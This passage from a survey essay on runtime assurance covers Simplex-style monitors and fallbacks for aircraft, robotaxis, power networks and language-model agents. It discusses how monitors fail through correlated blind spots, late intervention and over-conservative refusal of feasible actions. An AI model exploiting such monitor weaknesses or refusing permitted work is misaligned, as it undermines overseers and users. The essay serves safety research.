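The F-16's ground collision avoidance system, whose fallback is the fixed recovery manoeuvre described earlier, has been in service for years. The recovery in May 2016 is unusually clear evidence that it can save an aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues recount that a spoken warning sounded in the cockpit at about 11,000 feet and a command to pull up at about 8,000, and that the student's instructor called three times by radio. The student was unconscious and could not respond, so the aircraft would almost certainly have hit the ground without the system. In most cases where a backup intervenes, it is harder to be sure what would have happened otherwise.

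We can't tell from a single recovery how often the system fails. If we knew only that it had worked in one attempt, we could rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 95%. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time, we would need about 300 independent emergencies without a failure, and air forces try to avoid such emergencies.

The service record also comes from aircraft flown by human pilots. A learned controller might enter states that pilots avoid, such as steep dives at low altitude with the wings far from level. A proof about the recovery manoeuvre would still apply in those states if they met its assumptions, but the service statistics would not, because the emergencies would come from a different distribution. The existing system is therefore a good design to copy for a learned controller, but its record does not show how often it would fail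 with one.

Hobbs and colleagues list many other uses of runtime assurance, including road vehicles, walking robots and spacecraft. They describe it as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems. Its wide use shows that engineers find the architecture practical, but not that each of these systems has a fallback that has been proven safe.

### Where aviation standards stand

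To certify a system, an authority checks whether it meets a set of criteria for its class, which is different from proving a formal guarantee. The authority may accept tests and documents without a theorem, and a system with a formal guarantee may still fail to meet the criteria.

The most specific standard for this architecture is ASTM F3269-21, which ASTM International published in 2021. It sets out a practice for using runtime assurance to keep aircraft systems with complex functions within safe limits. NASA followed with preliminary recommendations in 2023. Slagel and colleagues describe both as guidance to help practitioners apply runtime assurance properly.

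Standards for machine learning in aircraft are less settled. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) review the available documents in *GURU*, a company's paper about its own automation system. They cite 2024 and 2026 guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and 2024 guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard. Grosvenor and colleagues note that these documents differ in status and do not form a single certification regime.

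In their reading, the aviation and space literature agrees on the basic arrangement. A learned component should operate behind an independently designed monitor, within hard limits and under human supervision. Together with documents from the nuclear industry, they condense this into five requirements:

- a validated reference, such as a physics model, that has the final decision
- an independent check of every consequential action during operation
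- explicit handling of uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs
- a human who can override the system
- a documented development process

This summary comes from people who sell a system built on this pattern, so they have an interest in finding agreement on it. It does fit the engineering argument for Simplex, since under the first two requirements the learned component doesn't make the final decision.

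The list is not specific enough for a safety proof. An independent check could block an action and still hand control to the fallback too late. None of the five requirements explicitly includes a fallback that works from every state in which the check may trigger it, or a limit on how often the check may be wrong over a whole flight. A detailed standard could add both under the first two headings.

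For now, regulators often rely on people as the last safeguard. Grosvenor and colleagues cite an airspace management system that the FAA put into service in September 2026 as its first use of artificial intelligence. Air traffic controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A person is also the fallback for the test-pilot alarm. A formal guarantee for either system would need evidence about how quickly and reliably that person responds.

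## Why most systems have no such guarantee

The strongest proofs in the previous section apply to machines whose motion is modelled by a few known equations and whose surroundings stay within stated limits. Most learned controllers lack such a model, a verified fallback or an alarm with a known error limit. More computing power would close some of these gaps, but others come from the places where the machines have to work.

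### Roads contain things nobody modelled

Eberhart and colleagues could prove their modelled car safe because they assumed a limit on how hard other cars brake. City streets are harder to model. According to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*, Waymo issued a recall after several of its cars drove into flooded streets. Amazon's Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they are not prepared for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond.

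Engineers can add floods to the model after the first such incident. The proof then covers floods, but it still does not cover smoke.

If a proof allowed for almost anything pedestrians might do, the car would hardly move. For example, if people on a pavement stand 1.5 metres from the car's path and any of them may run into it at 3 metres per second, the car has half a second to stop. Braking at 5 metres per second squared without any delay, it can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 2.5 metres per second (9 kilometres an hour) or less. A useful proof therefore has to assume that pedestrians behave more predictably than this, which cannot be proved mathematically.

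Robotaxis can be safer than human drivers without a formal proof. Engadget cites a report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's cars had about 65% fewer crashes than human drivers last year. Waymo claims 94% fewer accidents with serious injuries. A company with such a record may see little reason to pay for a proof about a simplified model of streets.

### When stopping is the hazard

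Many proofs assume that a car is safe while it is stationary. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* describes a case in which this assumption is doubtful. On 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo approached a railway crossing just as the warning lights began to flash. According to the company, the car calculated that braking hard enough to stop before the barrier arm might cause a car behind to hit it. It therefore stopped between the arm and the tracks. A train then passed, and Waymo says the car was more than 2.5 metres from the tracks and in no danger.

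A proof about this car would need an assumption about the driver behind. Eberhart and colleagues assume that following cars keep a safe distance, which would make hard braking before the arm acceptable. Without that assumption, the car may have had no clearly safe place to stop. Often the easiest way to make an assumption true is to avoid situations where it might fail. Waymo did this only after the incident, when it suspended routes with similar crossings while it carried out more tests.

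A stopped car may also not stay safe. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports that about a dozen Waymos got stuck in traffic after San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026. Some were stuck for so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. Nobody reported an injury. A designer could include battery charge as a state variable, but the proof would also have to assume a limit on how long a traffic jam can last.

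The problem grows when many cars stop for the same reason. Engadget reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan left at least 100 robotaxis stopped in the middle of the road. Legal Reader's *Robotaxi Malfunctions are Raising Safety Concerns* describes a blackout in San Francisco that switched off the traffic lights and left hundreds of Waymos stopped at intersections, where some blocked emergency vehicles. A proof that each car avoids collisions would not have ruled this out, because it does not cover whether a stopped car blocks others who need the road.

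Sudden stops have also injured people. A TechCrunch investigation of workplace-safety data, summarised by Engadget, found dozens of injuries among test drivers at Waymo and Zoox last year, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was abrupt braking, often for debris that did not exist. Zoox contractors also said the company's software sometimes shuts down and stops the car suddenly and dangerously. These reports do not show which stops came from a separate fallback and which from the ordinary driving software, but a fallback that brakes equally hard would put the people inside at the same risk.

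A conservative monitor, which reduces missed alarms but raises more false ones, is therefore not always the safer choice on a busy road. The designer has to limit both kinds of error, which may be impossible if sensor readings are nearly the same in dangerous and safe situations.

A fallback that moves the car out of the way after a collision must be able to detect a person under the car. Legal Reader describes the best-known accident involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, in which a different car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle ran her over, failed to detect her underneath, determined that it was safe to continue, and dragged her for 20 feet before it stopped. A fallback that always stops on the spot avoids this danger but may block an ambulance.

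### A power network with a tuned alarm

Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, studied a learned controller that does have a plausible fallback. The controller runs a simulated local electricity network, setting generator output, battery charging and transformer switch positions for each hour of the day. The goal is to keep costs low while staying within voltage and current limits. The fallback is a conventional optimiser that solves a simplified version of the network's equations for the current hour.

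The gate measures disagreement. Several critics, which are networks trained to predict how well an action will turn out, assess the controller's proposed command. If their predictions differ widely, the situation is probably unlike those in training, and the fallback takes over. Zhang sets the threshold as follows:

1. Simulate unusual days, for example with surges in demand or a loss of solar power.
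2. Keep the critical states, in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference controller.
3. Compute the critics' disagreement in each critical state.
4. Choose the threshold so that only a small share of these states, for instance 10%, lie below it.

This resembles the alarm for the taxiing aircraft, but it does not give a guarantee for whole runs, because Zhang uses individual states, while Sinha and colleagues used the first fault from each run. If a day contains five critical hours and the alarm has a 10% chance of missing each, the chance that it misses at least one can be anywhere from 10%, if the misses always coincide, to 50%, if they never do. Zhang claims only that the rule controls the share of critical *calibration* states that the fallback covers. Extending this claim to new days would require at least the assumption that real anomalies resemble the simulated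 ones.

| Critical calibration states below the threshold | Test episodes in which the fallback acts | Excess constraint cost removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The excess cost in the last column is how much the learned controller's violations exceed the reference controller's in critical states. Removing 94% of it is a good test result, but at that setting only about a quarter of the episodes ran without the fallback, so the network's operator would get much less use out of the learned controller.

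One reason for so many handovers may be that unfamiliar situations are not always dangerous. Standard anomaly detectors separated unusual episodes from normal ones almost as well as Zhang's score did, with areas under the curve of about 0.97 to 0.98, but their scores barely predicted which unusual episodes led to extra violations. The rank correlation between their scores and the extra violations was at most 0.11, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. Zhang's score reached 0.46, which still leaves many episodes in the wrong order.

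The fallback may also depend on the data that triggered the alarm. In Zhang's switching rule, the critics and the optimiser receive the same description of the network's state. In one test, an attacker falsified voltage readings and other measurements, and the critics' disagreement generally rose, as it should. But unless the optimiser has its own measurements, it would then calculate commands from the false data. The taxiing aircraft avoids this problem with its stored braking plan.

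Another difficulty is that the optimiser minimises the cost of only the present hour. One of the simulated networks has ten batteries, which can together supply 5 megawatts for about four hours. The optimiser may empty them in the afternoon and leave too little energy for the evening peak. Commands that satisfy the limits in the optimiser's equations in one hour can therefore lead to a later hour in which no command satisfies them. To turn this fallback into a verified one, a designer would have to find a set of states that the network never leaves while the fallback controls it, which Zhang does not attempt.

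### Safe driving that fails its mission

A guarantee covers only what its safe set describes, which is usually collision avoidance. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests what happens when a command is safe for the car but makes it fail its task. On a simulated motorway, a car had to pass certain checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and reach its goal on limited fuel. The researchers inserted faulty commands that skipped a checkpoint, led towards a restricted area or wasted fuel. They compared several gates, with 108 runs for each.

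| Gate | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-area violations | Fallback actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, checking only driving safety | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Checks the mission's present state | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Predicts driving safety and the mission | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

The completion rates have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The Simplex gate responded to traffic risks but detected none of the mission faults, because no command broke a rule it checked. The gate that checked the mission's present state found many faults and called the fallback about thirty times per run. It did not complete more missions, however, because it often intervened too late to save them.

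The main comparison used a hand-written planner. A smaller test with a learned driving network gave similar results over 36 runs per method. The network completed 28% of missions alone, 25% with the Simplex gate and 75% with the gate that also predicted the mission.

Looking ahead also led to some unnecessary refusals. In runs without faults, the predictive gate refused 8% of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. The irregular pattern suggests that these estimates rest on few runs.

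In principle, a designer can include mission requirements in the definition of the safe set, such as having enough fuel to reach every remaining checkpoint. But the recoverable set then contains only states from which the fallback can still complete the mission. The fallback in this study mainly keeps to its lane and slows down. That may be sensible in traffic, but it will not take the car to a checkpoint it has missed. A fuller specification therefore needs a more capable fallback, which is harder to verify.

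Of the 30 failures with the predictive gate, 24 involved a breach of the ordinary driving-safety limits, and 21 happened in dense traffic. Detection was missing or late in only nine of them.

### Language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions such as sending messages, making payments or directing a robot. Several papers from 2026 try to put such agents behind a gate. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that Simplex does not transfer easily to agents, because they fail through faulty reasoning and ignored protocols, not through hardware faults or explicit logic errors. It calls the adaptation an open question. But the cause of the failure should not matter much, since Simplex does not depend on why the untrusted controller gives a bad command. The harder task is to build the trusted parts around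 the controller.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) write in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* that today's systems typically lack "certified operating regions", verified fallbacks and formally specified conditions for switching to them. The operating region for the cart with strong brakes is *d* > *v*²/10. But for an agent that supports someone in distress, the state would have to include the person's mood and intentions, and no known equation predicts how a particular sentence will change them.

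Their own design, which they used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming conflicts in schools, places an observer between the language model and the user. The observer scores each proposed reply against a set of rules. In one example, the user's frustration is 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the reply must score at least 0.50 for empathy, with a tolerance of 0.05. A reply that scores 0.47 therefore passes. If a reply fails, as one scoring 0.21 would, the observer can have the model generate another or use a prepared one.

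Ramnauth and colleagues state that their design gives no absolute formal guarantee, because the observer can only estimate the user's state and social norms are hard to turn into measurable rules. Asking for another reply also brings back the problem of controllers that retry. The design can limit the number of attempts, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the safety check into three layers. In its example, a robot in a care home has to visit three rooms, check on the residents and bring water if needed. The first layer compares the robot's plan with its instructions and the home's rules before the robot looks at its surroundings. The second checks whether present conditions are among those for which engineers approved the robot, and keeps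 the robot out of one room because a clinical procedure is under way there. The third monitors movement and force while the robot acts. Bensalem and colleagues argue that one check cannot do all of this because the information it needs becomes available at different times.

If the layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the union bound gives

P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2.

If each layer's guarantee holds with probability 0.99, a plan is safe with probability at least 0.97, so its risk is at most 0.03. Over 34 plans, these bounds on the risk add up to more than 1, so the sum no longer guarantees anything.

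Nobody can yet estimate these probabilities with confidence. Bensalem and colleagues explain that each step an agent takes depends on what came before, and that the same instruction may produce a different plan next time. Standard statistical bounds assume independent cases, and researchers have not yet extended the alternatives to this setting. Unlike a Simplex proof, the probabilities do not carry over to a new language model, so engineers must re-estimate them after every change.

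Another weakness is using the same model to propose an action and to check it. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful action in 1% of cases and an independent checker misses 5% of those. Only 0.05% of all cases then end in harm. If the checker has exactly the same blind spots as the agent, it misses all the harmful actions, and the figure stays at 1%. Bensalem and colleagues note that leading language models share much of their training data. A second model may therefore help less than its error rate suggests. Grosvenor and colleagues point to experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where identical copies of a program have the same faults and engineers defend against this by building the backup differently.

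### Actions that cannot be undone

A cart approaches a wall gradually, so its gate can switch to the fallback while the cart is still several metres away. But an agent can go from a safe situation to an irreversible one in a single step, for instance by sending a confidential file to the wrong person. No fallback can take the file back, so the gate has to classify such an action correctly before the agent carries it out. Ramnauth and colleagues add that in social settings harm often builds up over many replies, each acceptable on its own, and is then difficult to reverse.

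Refusing to act is often a good fallback for software, since blocking a payment leaves the money where it was, but it can cause harm when an agent is halfway through a task. If an agent cancels an old insurance policy and the gate then blocks the purchase of a new one, the customer is left uninsured even though the fallback worked as intended. To avoid this, the gate would have to check that the rest of the plan can go ahead before it allows the cancellation, much as Black-Box Simplex checks a complete sequence before it allows the first command.

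*Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan against written rules before the agent uses any tool. A language model helps write the rules, and people check them. If a plan fails, the planner repairs it and tries again, up to a fixed limit. If no plan passes completely, *Soteria* falls back on the best partially verified one. A monitor can still block individual actions during the run, so this may work well in practice. But a Simplex system depends on a proof about its fallback, and *Soteria*'s fallback is only partially verified.

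*ADMITBench* (2026), a test for language models that advise industrial plants, borrows the separation between an untrusted adviser and an independent check from runtime assurance. It states that it does not inherit the formal guarantees of a verified runtime-assurance system.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to a temporary shortage of tools. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues made a general case for quantitative guarantees. Developers would build a mathematical model of the world, define in it what counts as harm, and prove a limit on the chance that an AI system causes that harm. ARIA, a British research funding agency, set up its Safeguarded AI programme to pursue the idea. Advocates of this approach hold that people can build the necessary models and proofs, increasingly with help from AI.

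The case for formal guarantees is strongest where the relevant part of the world is small and fully known. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) claims a guarantee of this kind for some problem domains, based on rules about what each agent can see and do. In one of its examples, two agents share a budget of $100,000. If they act independently, both may spend at the same moment and exceed the budget. For example, if $60,000 is already spent, each agent could see $40,000 left and spend $30,000, bringing the total to $120,000. If one component has to approve all payments in turn, a proof can rule out overspending for every possible language model, because the state is a single known number and refusing a payment always keeps the total within the limit. The proof does not show that the agents spend the money wisely.

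Critics respond that the model of the world is the weak point, even when the proof is good, and the literature gives them considerable support. Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot had a proof about its fallback, but its model had only two state variables, and the robot at first strayed several metres from its path. Bensalem and colleagues prefer a yes-or-no proof where one is achievable, but argue that noisy sensors and incomplete observations weaken such proofs in real conditions, with any controller.

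A safety proof can hold even if its model is inaccurate, as long as the model includes everything that might happen. The proofs about drones and carts rely on such pessimistic models. In the pedestrian example, however, a sufficiently pessimistic model of a street allows the car to travel at only 9 kilometres an hour. A useful guarantee needs a model that is pessimistic enough to cover everything that might happen but precise enough to let the system do its job. Advocates of these guarantees have shown that such models exist for some machines in controlled surroundings, but not for a city street or a conversation.

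Bensalem and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees the right target for a whole agent, because language models and their surroundings both behave unpredictably. They suggest guarantees that weaken gradually as conditions move away from the assumptions, since probabilities estimated under one set of conditions may not hold under another. A designer can measure how far conditions have moved in metres or seconds for a machine, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure of distance for the meaning of a plan written in words.

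Many safety engineers take a more modest position. Zheng and colleagues would use proofs only for components and connections whose correctness people can specify, and cover the rest with testing and a Simplex layer. Engineers can use the formal constraints to choose which situations to test, and a failed test shows where the model behind the proof is wrong. A language model may help write specifications, but independent tools have to check them.

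Agent-C, a system cited by Bensalem and colleagues, provides practical evidence for this approach. It enforces rules about the order of an agent's actions and achieved perfect compliance on simulated retail and airline tasks. Bensalem and colleagues point out that it does not check physical conditions or movement. This may hardly matter for an airline's booking agent, but it leaves much of the danger from a care-home robot unchecked.

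The usual objection is that people may mistake a partial proof for a complete one. A customer who hears that a robot has a "verified" controller may not ask whether the verification covered wheel slip. To address this, Zheng and colleagues propose writing down the assumptions at every connection between components and checking them while the system runs. A camera network, for example, would report the conditions under which its estimates are reliable, and output "unknown" when those conditions no longer hold. This exposes the gaps and gives the gate a signal to act on, provided that the network can detect when it has left familiar conditions. Grosvenor and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates get worse in unfamiliar conditions, which is when the gate needs them most.
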